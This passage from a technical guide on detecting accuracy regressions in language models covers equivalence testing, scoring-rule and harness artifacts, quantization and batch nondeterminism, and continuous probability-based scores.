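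SE = (1 ÷ N) × √(Σ_c (Σᵢ (dᵢ − δ))²),

where i runs over the items in cluster c. Miller measured the effect of clustering on the scores of single models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, RACE-H, it rose by only 10%.

It is less clear whether school subjects should count as clusters. Kotawala compared two neighbouring models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard that differed by 6.6 points. If the items were independent, 432 would be enough to detect a gap of that size. Treating the 14 subjects as clusters raises the requirement to 13,621 items, more than the benchmark contains, because the gap comes largely from particular subjects. Clustering by subject is appropriate for a claim about subjects that the benchmark doesn't cover. A tester who cares only about these 14 can treat them as fixed and report each one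 separately.

A significant result also applies only to the copy tested. Singh compressed models with two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using five different samples of the text these methods use to decide how to round. In 5 of 8 comparisons, changing the sample was enough to reverse which method scored higher. A tester comparing compression methods therefore needs several copies from each, made with different samples.

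### Why "not significant" does not mean "no loss"

With 1,000 items and a flip rate of 10%, the McNemar test misses a true one-point drop about three times in four. A report of "no significant loss" from such a test is therefore weak evidence that accuracy held. Singh writes that "detection is not certification" and recommends an equivalence test, in which the developer must show that any drop is smaller than a set margin.

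The tester first sets a margin m, the largest change that would be acceptable. The usual procedure, called TOST for "two one-sided tests", then asks whether the data rule out both a loss larger than m and a gain larger than m. This is the case if the 90% confidence interval for the change, which extends 1.645 standard errors either way, lies entirely between −m and +m. For a regression check, only the loss matters. A non-inferiority test therefore requires just

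δ + 1.645 × SE < m.

The FP8 copy of the 8B model gained 0.04 points with a standard error of 0.19. The left side is −0.04 + 0.31 = 0.27, so the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.3 points on questions like these. This bound supports using the copy much more strongly than its p-value of 0.60 does.

For the FP8 cache, the same sum is 0.79 + 0.31 = 1.10 points, so this set-up fails with a margin of one point but passes with a margin of two. It can pass even though its loss is highly significant, because a loss can be real and still small enough to accept. The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or they could always pick one that the new version meets.

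If the true difference in accuracy is zero, a non-inferiority test needs 6.18 × f ÷ m² items for 80% power, where f is the flip rate and m is the margin. Singh also uses the factor 6.18 for the two-sided equivalence test, but there it gives only about 60% power. The equivalence test needs a factor of 8.56 to reach 80%. For MMLU, with a flip rate of 14% and a margin of two points, that means about 3,000 items instead of Singh's 2,164. The test needs even more items if the new version is slightly worse.

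Public evaluations rarely meet such requirements. Among 309 comparisons of newer compressed models in Singh's collection, 17% were equivalent within two points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% had too little data to support either conclusion. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with the item-level results that readers would need to check the claim.

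*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation design that combines equivalence bounds fixed in advance with two kinds of control. The first compares two samples from the same model, where any significant difference is a false alarm. The second uses changes with a known effect, which the test should detect. To adapt this to likelihood scoring, a tester can run the old version on a second machine as the first control, and a copy deliberately damaged to lower its accuracy by about the amount that matters as the second. If the test doesn't detect the drop in the damaged copy, then finding no significant drop in the new version is only weak evidence that its accuracy has held.

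## When the measurement changes and the model does not

A significance test can show that accuracy fell by more than chance would explain, but not that the model caused the drop. The tester may have changed something else between the two runs, such as the harness version or the prompt. Even if the setup is identical, a bias in the scoring can affect the new model more than the old one.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, write the result of a comparison as

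measured change = true change + instrument change.

The instrument is everything used to score a model, including the prompt, the scoring rule and the software. The instrument change is the instrument's error on the new model version minus its error on the old one.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face tested eight models with three implementations of MMLU: the original code from the University of California, Berkeley; Stanford's evaluation suite HELM; and the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness, which had produced the leaderboard's scores.

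All three programs placed five solved examples before the question and listed the options under letters. The prompts differed only slightly. The harness, for instance, left out the line that names the subject and added the word "Choices:". The marking differed more:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM took the model's most probable next token and marked the item wrong if this was anything but the correct letter.
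- The harness scored each letter together with the full text of its option, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

The table shows the accuracy of six of the models in per cent.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
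| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B ranked third under the original code and HELM but first under the harness. Contributors then rewrote the harness's MMLU test to match the original code. A tester comparing scores from before and after this update would have seen LLaMA-65B gain about 15 points and Falcon-7B lose about 10, although neither model's weights had changed.

Both the prompts and the scoring differed, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. *Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) kept the prompts the same and changed only the scoring. Switching from the raw score to the per-character score raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy by 19.0 points on HellaSwag and lowered it by 4.4 points on MMLU.

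### What to hold fixed

Other studies have measured the effect of individual settings on a model with fixed weights. *Mind the Gap* (2025) varied the prompt layout and the space before the answer letter. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), a paper on storing texts in a form that a model can reuse, includes a test of a wrong chat template. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models through six inference libraries. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the hardware and the batch size.

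| Setting | What changed | Model and test | Effect on accuracy (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness version | original code → January 2023 harness | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | −14.8 | Hugging Face |
| Scoring rule | raw → per character | Llama 2 70B, HellaSwag | +19.0 | Pimentel and colleagues |
| Prompt layout | question first → options first | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | −15.9 | *Mind the Gap* |
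| Solved examples | none → five | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +1.9 | *Mind the Gap* |
| Tokenization of the letter | without space → with space | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +2.5 | *Mind the Gap* |
| Chat template | correct → wrong | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, questions about a given text | −4.8 | *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* |
| Start-of-text token | extra token added | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics, written answers | −8.3 | Pape and colleagues |
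| GPU type, GPU count and batch size | 12 combinations | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, competition mathematics, written answers | standard deviation of 0.9 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Numerical precision | FP16 → BF16 (two 16-bit formats) | Gemma 3 1B, several benchmarks | up to 3.1% of choices changed | Abbas and colleagues |

The figures for written answers don't apply directly to likelihood scoring, because one changed token in a written answer can change the rest of the text, while likelihood scoring fixes every token in advance. But an extra start-of-text token changes the prompt itself, so it would also affect likelihood scores, perhaps by a different amount.

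Some of these changes are hard to notice. Pape and colleagues applied each model's chat template themselves and switched the inference library Ollama to its "raw" mode, but Ollama still added the extra token. The wrong chat template came with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose weights were identical to the official ones. Even with the correct template, which has a date field, the same item can produce different prompts on different days unless the tester keeps the date constant.

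Test programs differ in whether they score the token "D" or " D", with a leading space, and this difference is just as easy to miss. *Mind the Gap* reports that including the space in the token raised accuracy on MMLU for all 15 models tested, and on HellaSwag by over 11 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. The choice also changed the top model on MMLU from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B.

Published descriptions rarely contain enough detail to rebuild an old set-up. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers that ran open models locally and linked to no code, and only 36% of these named the inference library. Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to publish their exact evaluation code and prompts. Researchers who use EleutherAI's harness now commonly do this by naming the task and the version of the code.

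### When one set-up treats two versions differently

Using the same settings for both versions isn't always enough to tell whether a model has regressed. *Mind the Gap* reports that Gemma 3 4B scores 56.3% on MMLU as a base model and 57.4% after instruction tuning if the software scores the letter without the space. With the space, it scores 58.0% and 57.8%. Tuning therefore appears to produce a gain of 1.2 points without the space but a loss of 0.2 points with it, because including the space changes the base model's score more than the tuned model's.

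Abbas and colleagues analyse this kind of error with a formula for tests that have a yes-or-no result. They apply it to the detection of refusals, but it also illustrates the problem for multiple choice. Suppose a version knows the answer to a share π of the items. The harness marks a known item as correct with probability s and an unknown one with probability g. The measured accuracy is then

m = s · π + g · (1 − π).

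If s and g are the same for both versions, the measured change is (s − g) times the change in π. With s = 0.9 and g = 0.25, a fall in π from 60% to 50% lowers the measured accuracy from 64.0% to 57.5%. The test understates the loss, but measured accuracy still falls whenever π falls, as long as s is larger than g.

Now suppose that π stays at 60% and s falls from 0.9 to 0.8, perhaps because the new version is worse at linking letters to options. Accuracy falls from 64% to 58%, although the model's knowledge is unchanged. In a real multiple-choice test, nobody can observe π, s and g separately, so a single accuracy figure can't distinguish these two cases.

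Developers can also cause such a difference on purpose. Biderman and colleagues report that some people fine-tuned models to fit the format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, including the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness. A model trained this way may score higher than its predecessor with the same set-up without learning anything about the subjects.

### A gain or a loss, depending on the scoring rule

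Abbas and colleagues tested how much the choice of scoring rule can distort the measured effect of quantization. They used eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and TinyLlama families. They ran each model at 16-bit precision and with two quantization methods from the bitsandbytes library. NF4 stores the weights in 4 bits and computes in 16 bits. LLM.int8() uses 8 bits for the weights and most of the activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing text.

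One of the benchmarks was HaluEval, where the model chooses between a correct answer and an invented one. The table shows how 4-bit quantization changed the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B on the same 2,000 HaluEval items.

| Scoring | Change in accuracy (points) | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze, per token | +9.8 | yes |
| Cloze, raw | +0.8 | no |
| Lettered, options in the released order | −13.6 | yes |
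| Lettered, averaged over both orders | −7.3 | yes |

A developer could report from these data that compression made the model much better, much worse or no different. Adding more items of the same kind wouldn't show which conclusion is right, because three of the four figures are already statistically significant and they differ in direction.

The two cloze rules differ only in whether they divide by length, so their disagreement comes from items whose two answers differ in length. Quantization seems to have changed how this model scores long answers relative to short ones, rather than making it better at recognising invented answers.

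Across all the models and benchmarks in the comparison, ten changes in accuracy were significant under per-token cloze scoring. Only one of them, a 3.9-point loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B on ARC-Easy, was also significant in the same direction under both the raw and PMI rules. None of the six significant effects of 4-bit quantization on HaluEval met this condition.

Abbas and colleagues then compared cloze and lettered scoring over 64 changes, one for each combination of eight models, two quantization methods and four sets of items. If both formats measured the same loss or gain, a model that lost more than others under one should usually do so under the other. The rank correlation between the two sets of changes was only 0.10.

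Chance alone lowers such a correlation, so the researchers estimated how high it could have been. They split the items of each set into random halves, measured every change on both halves and correlated the results. This reliability was 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for lettered scoring. The highest correlation to expect between two measures with these reliabilities is

√(0.70 × 0.84) ≈ 0.77.

The observed 0.10 is far below this ceiling, so noise can't explain the disagreement. The per-token and raw cloze rules correlated at 0.60, close to their own ceiling of 0.62.

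### How quantization shifts position preference

Part of the disagreement comes from position preference. In the released version of HaluEval, the correct answer is always listed first. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% with the options in this order and 0.5% with the order reversed, so it almost always chose the first option. TinyLlama scored 18.8% in the original order and 80.2% in the reversed order, so it usually chose the second. Under cloze scoring, both models scored close to chance (50%).

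A preference for the option listed first would do less harm to a comparison if it stayed constant. To check this, Abbas and colleagues measured how often each model chose the first option across both orders of the options. Four-bit quantization changed this rate significantly in all eight models, raising it in five and lowering it in three, by up to 11 points. LLM.int8() lowered the rate in three models. The shifts on single benchmarks were sometimes much larger. SmolLM2-360M's rate on ARC-Easy rose by 59.5 points at 4 bits.

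Suppose a model answers 30% of the items on a two-option test correctly whichever order the options are in, and picks by position on the rest. If it picks the first option on half of the rest, its accuracy is 65% in either order. After quantization, it still answers the same 30% correctly in either order, but it picks the first option on 70% of the rest.

| Place of the correct answer | Before | After | Change (points) |
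|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 65% | 79% | +14 |
| Always second | 65% | 51% | −14 |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 0 |

TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also lists the correct answer first in the single-answer version that Abbas and colleagues used. On that version, the effect of quantization was significant in 10 of 32 tests with lettered scoring and in none of 48 with cloze scoring. The lettered effects mostly matched changes in how often the models chose the first option.

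Position preference doesn't explain everything, though. Even with the lettered results averaged over all cyclic orders of the options, their correlation with the cloze changes was only 0.13. Quantization may also have weakened the models' ability to connect a letter with its option, which averaging over orders can't restore.

Including SmolLM2-135M, SmolLM2-360M and TinyLlama probably lowered the correlation, because they fell to chance on ARC-Easy in the lettered format. All eight models have fewer than two billion parameters, and the study covers only two quantization methods and one lettered prompt. It is still unknown whether the formats agree better for larger models or for other quantization methods such as GPTQ and AWQ.

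Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for small models, and counting a change as established only if it has the same sign and is significant under more than one length correction. This is good advice for models that can't use the answer letters. For strong models, lettered scoring often distinguishes versions better, so relying on cloze scores alone could hide a real loss.

### Rounding and the order of addition

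Two runs with the same prompt, scoring rule and weights may still produce slightly different log-likelihoods because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which they add its parts.

Yuan and colleagues give an example using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, and a result between the two is rounded to the nearer one.

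- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result for these numbers. BF16 is also coarser for larger numbers. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart. If the software stores a model's raw outputs in this format, the smallest nonzero difference between two tokens' outputs in that range corresponds to a 13% difference in probability.

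A model computes each intermediate value by adding up many products, and a graphics processor divides this work among its cores. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the order in which parallel threads finish. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this. It points out that the same matrix multiplication on the same data always gives exactly the same result, and that the operations a language model needs to process a text are normally just as repeatable.

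According to Thinking Machines, results change mainly because the batch size does. With a large batch, each core can add up the numbers for one request by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a single sum among several of them and combine the partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it, so the same request may produce different results.

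The evidence from likelihood scoring supports this explanation. Kübler and colleagues found that no likelihood-scored answers changed when they repeated a run exactly, but some did when they changed the hardware. Abbas and colleagues also found no changed choices when they repeated the same arrangement of batches. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, 385 of 388 reference results agreed between separate launches, and the other three were near ties. In another of the paper's experiments, all 11,900 agreed.

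At 16-bit precision, these differences are usually too small to change the model's choice when one option is clearly ahead. In a check on 360 items, splitting a batch in two changed log-probabilities by at most about 0.1 and didn't change any choice. A shift of that size can change the margin between two options by at most about 0.2, so only items with a smaller margin than that could have changed.

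Other parts of the serving software can change the order of addition. Pape and colleagues mention prefix caching, which stores the model's internal results for a repeated beginning of a prompt and so processes the text in separate pieces. They traced the differences between libraries through the models' layers and found that small deviations accumulated from one layer to the next, with no single faulty layer.

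### Why LLM.int8() answers depend on the batch

Rounding activations to 8 bits makes these small differences matter much more. The method moves every value to the nearest of a limited number of steps. If the steps are 0.1 apart, 4.149 becomes 4.1 and 4.151 becomes 4.2. A difference of 0.002, which a change of batch could easily cause, has grown to 0.1.

Abbas and colleagues scored 500 HaluEval items with six models and batched the requests in four different ways, including one at a time. With LLM.int8() quantization, regrouping the requests changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of a model's choices, compared with at most 0.6% at 16-bit precision. Depending on the model, regrouping changed 57% to 119% as many choices as quantization itself appeared to change, and for two models it changed more.

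Padding has a similar effect. To process texts of different lengths together, software lengthens the shorter ones with meaningless tokens, which the model is set to ignore. Padding single items changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the choices with LLM.int8() and at most 0.4% at 16-bit precision.

The dependence on the batch could have come from rounding the activations or from the way outliers are selected. LLM.int8() rounds most activations to 8 bits but keeps unusually large ones, the outliers, in 16 bits. It selects the outliers from the whole batch, so one request could affect how the software processes another. When the researchers switched off the special treatment of outliers, the dependence remained in five of the six models. When they instead kept practically all activations in 16 bits, it disappeared in every model. Rounding the activations is therefore enough to cause the dependence, although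 selecting outliers from the whole batch may add to it.

NF4 rounds only the weights, which are the same in every batch. Regrouping changed at most 0.4% of its choices. Other methods that round activations to 8 bits could have the same problem as LLM.int8(), but this study didn't test them.

When a model is compared with its LLM.int8() copy, most of the flipped items may be ones that would also flip if only the batch changed. Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring one request at a time, or at least using the same batches and padding for both versions. Scoring one request at a time is slower, but it matches how a phone or laptop would normally run a small model.

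### A control procedure

A tester who finds a drop in accuracy can check for most of these errors by rerunning the old version once and doing a few analyses. The checks that need no new computation are worth doing first.

1. Compare the prompts of the two runs as token numbers, because an extra start-of-text token or a moved space may be invisible in the printed text. The comparison also needs item identifiers that are unique across all benchmarks. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, numbering items by position led to 1,464 cases in which items from different datasets had the same identifier.

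2. Rerun the old version with today's set-up. Suppose the old version scored 64.0% last year, the new one scores 60.5% today, and the old one scores 61.5% when the tester runs it again. Of the apparent drop of 3.5 points, 2.5 come from the set-up and 1.0 from the change of version. Only the drop from 61.5% to 60.5% should go into the significance test.

3. Run the old version once more with a different batch size. The number of flips between its two runs shows how many to expect from rounding alone. For LLM.int8(), this number can be large enough to make single flips uninformative.

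4. Score both versions under a second rule. With a complete log, raw and length-normalised scores need no new run. If the loss appears under only one length correction, the new version may have changed its preference for long or short answers. Comparing cloze and lettered scoring requires new requests, but it can show whether the loss is limited to one format.

5. Reorder the options for both versions if the test uses letters, and count how often each version chooses each position. If the loss shrinks to almost nothing after averaging over all cyclic orders, a shift in position preference probably caused it.

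6. Read the flipped items, beginning with those whose margin fell most.

If the old version is no longer available, the tester can rerun another model that has results from the old set-up. If that model's score has also changed, the set-up is at least partly responsible, although the effect may differ in size between models. For models behind a company's interface, Pape and colleagues recommend recording the date and all request settings, repeating important tests, and treating the results as valid only for that time.

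A drop in accuracy that appears under only one scoring rule or format can still matter. If a company's product asks the model to choose a letter, a new version that handles letters badly is worse for that product, even if it has lost no knowledge. The checks help the developer identify the problem correctly and avoid retraining the model on chemistry when the cause is a bias toward option A.

Reading the flipped items can reveal causes that the other checks miss. If most of the newly wrong answers are the longest option or have the same letter, the scoring is the likely cause. If the prompts end mid-sentence, the software may have cut them off at a length limit. Several lost items on the same topic, with large drops in margin in more than one format, are much better evidence that the new version has lost knowledge.

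## Following the probability of the correct answer instead of right and wrong

Accuracy falls when a small shift in probability changes a nearly tied answer from right to wrong, but it stays the same when the probability of the correct answer drops sharply without changing the model's answer. The two invented items below, both with lettered options, show one case each. To keep the numbers simple, the examples assume that the model gives all its probability to the four letters.

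| Item | Version | Correct option | Best wrong option | Other two | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.12, 0.10 | right |
| 1 | new | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.13, 0.11 | wrong |
| 2 | old | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.05, 0.03 | right |
| 2 | new | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.14, 0.10 | right |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% because of item 1 alone. The average probability of the correct option falls from 0.60 to 0.46, and almost nine tenths of that fall comes from item 2.

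### Five continuous scores

A tester who has saved every option's log-likelihood can compute scores that reflect both changes without rerunning the model. In the table, ℓₖ is the log-likelihood of option k, g is the correct option, and b is the correct option's length in bytes, which is 1 for a letter.

| Score | Formula | Item 1 | Item 2 | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | ℓ_g − highest ℓₖ among the wrong options | 0.05 → −0.05 | 1.90 → 0.96 | higher |
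| Answer probability | e^ℓ_g | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.80 → 0.55 | higher |
| Relative probability | q_g = e^ℓ_g ÷ Σₖ e^ℓₖ | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.80 → 0.55 | higher |
| Brier score | (1 − q_g)² + sum of qₖ² over the wrong options | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.06 → 0.28 | lower |
| Bits per byte | −ℓ_g ÷ (b × ln 2) | 1.32 → 1.43 | 0.32 → 0.86 | lower |

The margin is the score most closely tied to accuracy, because the item is wrong whenever the margin is negative.

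Relative probability is the correct option's share of the total probability the model assigns to the listed options. It equals the answer probability here only because the model assigns no probability to any other text. In the earlier example about the Earth's core, "iron" has an answer probability of 0.30 but a relative probability of 0.65.

The Brier score also uses these shares. It is 0 if the model puts all the probability on the correct option and 2 if it puts all of it on one wrong option. The LM Evaluation Harness can report it, along with bits per byte.

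Bits per byte uses only the correct option and divides its log-likelihood by its length. This matters in cloze scoring, where long answers have tiny probabilities. "A bathtub", with a log-likelihood of −6.0, has an answer probability of 0.0025, so an average over many items would depend mostly on those with short answers. Qian and colleagues also use a version of answer probability that divides the log-likelihood by the number of characters before exponentiating. This gives 0.51 for "A bathtub", which is a typical probability per character, not the probability of the option. Their PMI version isn't a probability either, since it can exceed 1, and for "A bathtub" it would be 665.

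Unlike a per-token average, none of the five scores uses a token count, so a tester can compare them between versions with different tokenizers. The comparison is still very slightly inexact, because the harness scores only one way of splitting the option into tokens, and the model also assigns some probability to other ways.

### Evidence from models in training

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied the steps that turn a log-likelihood into a right-or-wrong mark. For each item, they measured the correlation between the score and training compute across models of the same family. On the harder part of ARC, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of items when the score was the correct option's log-likelihood. The share fell to about 40% with relative probability and was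 lower still with accuracy.

The Brier score did about as badly as relative probability, so a continuous score isn't necessarily a steady one. Much of the problem comes from including the probabilities of the wrong options, which also change in hard-to-predict ways as models grow.

That is a reason to expect answer probability and bits per byte to be smoother than accuracy. It is also their weakness, because a model that raises the probability of all four options equally gets a higher answer probability without becoming better at choosing. Something close to this happened when Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the options without the question.

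Qian and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of the scores, with 80 tasks. Their 26 small models have 2 billion parameters each, and the three criteria by which they judge a set-up have these exact definitions:

- Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score.
- Non-randomness is the best model's final score minus the chance level, divided by the typical variation over a model's last five checkpoints.
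- Ranking consistency is the agreement between the order of the models at one checkpoint and at the next.

The table shows how often each score did better in otherwise identical setups. The larger models are OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

| Share of comparisons won (%) | 2B models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, all criteria | 93 | 63 |
| Answer probability, monotonicity | 92 | 44 |
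| Answer probability, ranking consistency | 92 | 52 |
| Accuracy, all criteria | 6 | 37 |
| Accuracy, monotonicity | 9 | 53 |

Many small models score close to chance, where accuracy hardly changes until the correct option becomes more probable than the others.

The 63% for larger models is less convincing. It is an average over three criteria, and on two of them answer probability won only about half the comparisons. Answer probability must therefore have won about 93% on the third, non-randomness, which is a criterion that favours it. Qian and colleagues take 0 as the chance level of answer probability, so a model that gives each of four letters a probability of 0.25 counts as well above chance. With three models, the rankings also rest on very few comparisons, and Qian and colleagues call the differences between small and large models suggestive.

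The choice of set-up can reverse a conclusion. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of texts, in two ways. One set-up used cloze scoring, raw scores and accuracy. The other used letters, character normalisation and answer probability. The two also rescaled and averaged the tasks differently. Kendall's τ between the rankings was −0.6 (1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones), so 12 of the 15 pairs of models were in the opposite order. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 collection came first under one set-up and last under the other.

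Five things changed at once, so the reversal can't be attributed to the score alone. The answer letters are a likely cause, because models of this size mostly can't use them. The probability of the correct letter may then depend mainly on how likely the model is to write any letter at all.

All three criteria concern how a score behaves during training. A score could meet them and still measure something narrow, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge.

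### Noise between checkpoints

A drop between two checkpoints may reverse a little later in training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the harder part of ARC varied within a 1.7-point range over its last 30 checkpoints. A paired test can show that two of these checkpoints differ, but not that the difference will last.

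Here, a benchmark's noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last checkpoints, divided by the average score. The signal is the gap between the best and worst of a group of models with similar training budgets, divided by the group's average. For models of about 1.5 billion parameters, HellaSwag has a signal of 0.180 and a noise of 0.005. ARC's harder part has a similar signal, 0.193, but more noise, 0.021. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 40 for HellaSwag and 9 for ARC's harder part.

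The ratio of the spread between comparable models to the noise depends on the models. For Social IQa, it falls from 8.7 at this size to 2.0 at 32 billion parameters, where a decline in performance would be hard to recognise.

Noise between checkpoints also gives a rough idea of how much a model's scores would change if the developer trained it again. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different random starting weights and ten with the data in a different order. These models differed most on the benchmarks where scores were also noisy between checkpoints. Developers who can't afford a second training run can at least evaluate the checkpoints they already have. About 20 checkpoints are enough to estimate the noise to within 20% on most benchmarks.

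Bits per byte usually has a much better ratio than accuracy. The table also shows how often two training collections ranked in the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with 1-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Ratio, accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Same order, accuracy (%) | Same order, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder part | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
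| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7 | 65.7 |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7 | 75.0 |
| Average score on 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0 | 83.7 |

The last row includes mathematics and programming tasks, for which the usual score is the share of correct written answers.

On CommonsenseQA the ratio rises almost eightfold but the rankings agree slightly less often, so a higher ratio doesn't guarantee better agreement. The paper's formula uses the same score to rank the small and large models, so the last column shows that a ranking by bits per byte tends to persist as models grow. It doesn't show that bits per byte predicts which large model will be more accurate.

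A benchmark can have a high signal-to-noise ratio even when models score no better than chance on it. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights, and divided the average score by its standard deviation. For MMLU in the lettered format, this ratio was 52 for accuracy and 348 for a probability-based score. But the average accuracy was 25.9% and the average probability score was 0.251, both at chance. The probability score had little noise because the models had not yet learned to do the task. Heineman and colleagues avoid this problem by using the spread between models as the signal.

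Averaging over several checkpoints is another remedy, and it works with accuracy too. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of each model, agreement between 60-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models rose from 62% to 77% of the pairs, using the usual scores averaged over 30 benchmarks. With bits per byte, it rose only from 69% to 71%. On single benchmarks the gain was often negligible, and accuracy on MMLU showed no gain. Still, a developer who suspects damage at some point in training can, with little computation, compare the average of five checkpoints before it with the average of five after it.

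### Choosing informative items

A tester can also reduce noise by choosing better questions and keeping the right-or-wrong marks. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrow a method from computerised school tests, which give harder questions to pupils who are doing well. They model the probability that a language model of ability θ answers an item correctly as

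P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a, its discrimination, is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. They estimated both from the public results of 102 models. The value of an item for measuring θ is its Fisher information,

I = a² · P · (1 − P).

An item provides the most information when P, the model's probability of answering it correctly, is 0.5. An item with a P of 0.95 provides less than a fifth as much, and an item with low discrimination provides little at any ability. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability, θ, and picks the most informative remaining item.

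Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six models in training and six benchmarks. With 100 items per benchmark, their measure of step-to-step variation was 19.8 for accuracy on random items and 6.1 for their method. Estimating ability from random items gave 17.8, so most of the improvement came from the choice of items. The method also chose fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in its MMLU sets compared with 0.75 in random sets of 100 items.

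In regression testing, two versions that answer differently get different questions, so the tester can't pair their results item by item or count flips. A simple solution is to choose a set of questions suited to the old version's ability and give it to both versions. The difficulty estimates also need regular updates, because the method treats all items that none of the 102 models could answer as equally hard, and a much stronger model will soon reach them.

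### When the probability falls and no answer changes

The main objection to continuous scores is that they can fall even when the model chooses the same options as before. One possible cause is a change in style. If a new version begins half its replies with "The answer is" instead of a letter, the probability of every letter halves, and a correct option's answer probability drops from, say, 0.80 to 0.40. Bits per byte also gets worse. The margin, the relative probability and the Brier score stay the same, because they compare the options only with each other.

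A change in calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right, can affect those three scores. Halving the log-likelihood of every option in item 2, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, turns the old values of 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 into 0.55, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.11. These match the new version's probabilities apart from rounding. The whole loss on item 2 could therefore come from the model becoming less sure of everything while its preferences stay the same.

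Instruction tuning often concentrates the probability on one option. This raises the probability of the correct answer on items the model already got right, which could hide a real loss on other items.

To check for this, a tester can divide all of the new version's log-likelihoods by one constant, chosen so that its probabilities are on average as spread out as the old version's. This can't change which option ranks first under raw scoring. If the gap in relative probability disappears, the cause is probably a general change in confidence. If the gap remains, especially if it is concentrated in one subject, the new version has probably lost some ability to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

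A general loss of confidence can still be harmful. If an application samples its answers from the model's probabilities, it now gets item 2 wrong 45% of the time instead of 20%. Smaller margins also make later flips more likely.

Most studies that favour continuous scores followed base models through pre-training, where style changes little from one checkpoint to the next. They are good evidence for using these scores on pre-training checkpoints, but much weaker evidence for using them on a newly tuned chatbot.

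### Testing a paired difference

The coin-toss test for flips doesn't work with continuous scores, because it ignores the size of each change. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test instead:

1. For each item, subtract the new version's score from the old version's, so that a loss is positive. For the Brier score and bits per byte, subtract the other way round.
2. Average these differences.
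3. Give each difference a random plus or minus sign and average again. Repeat this m times, for example 10,000.
4. Count the number of times r that the random average is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (r + 1) ÷ (m + 1).

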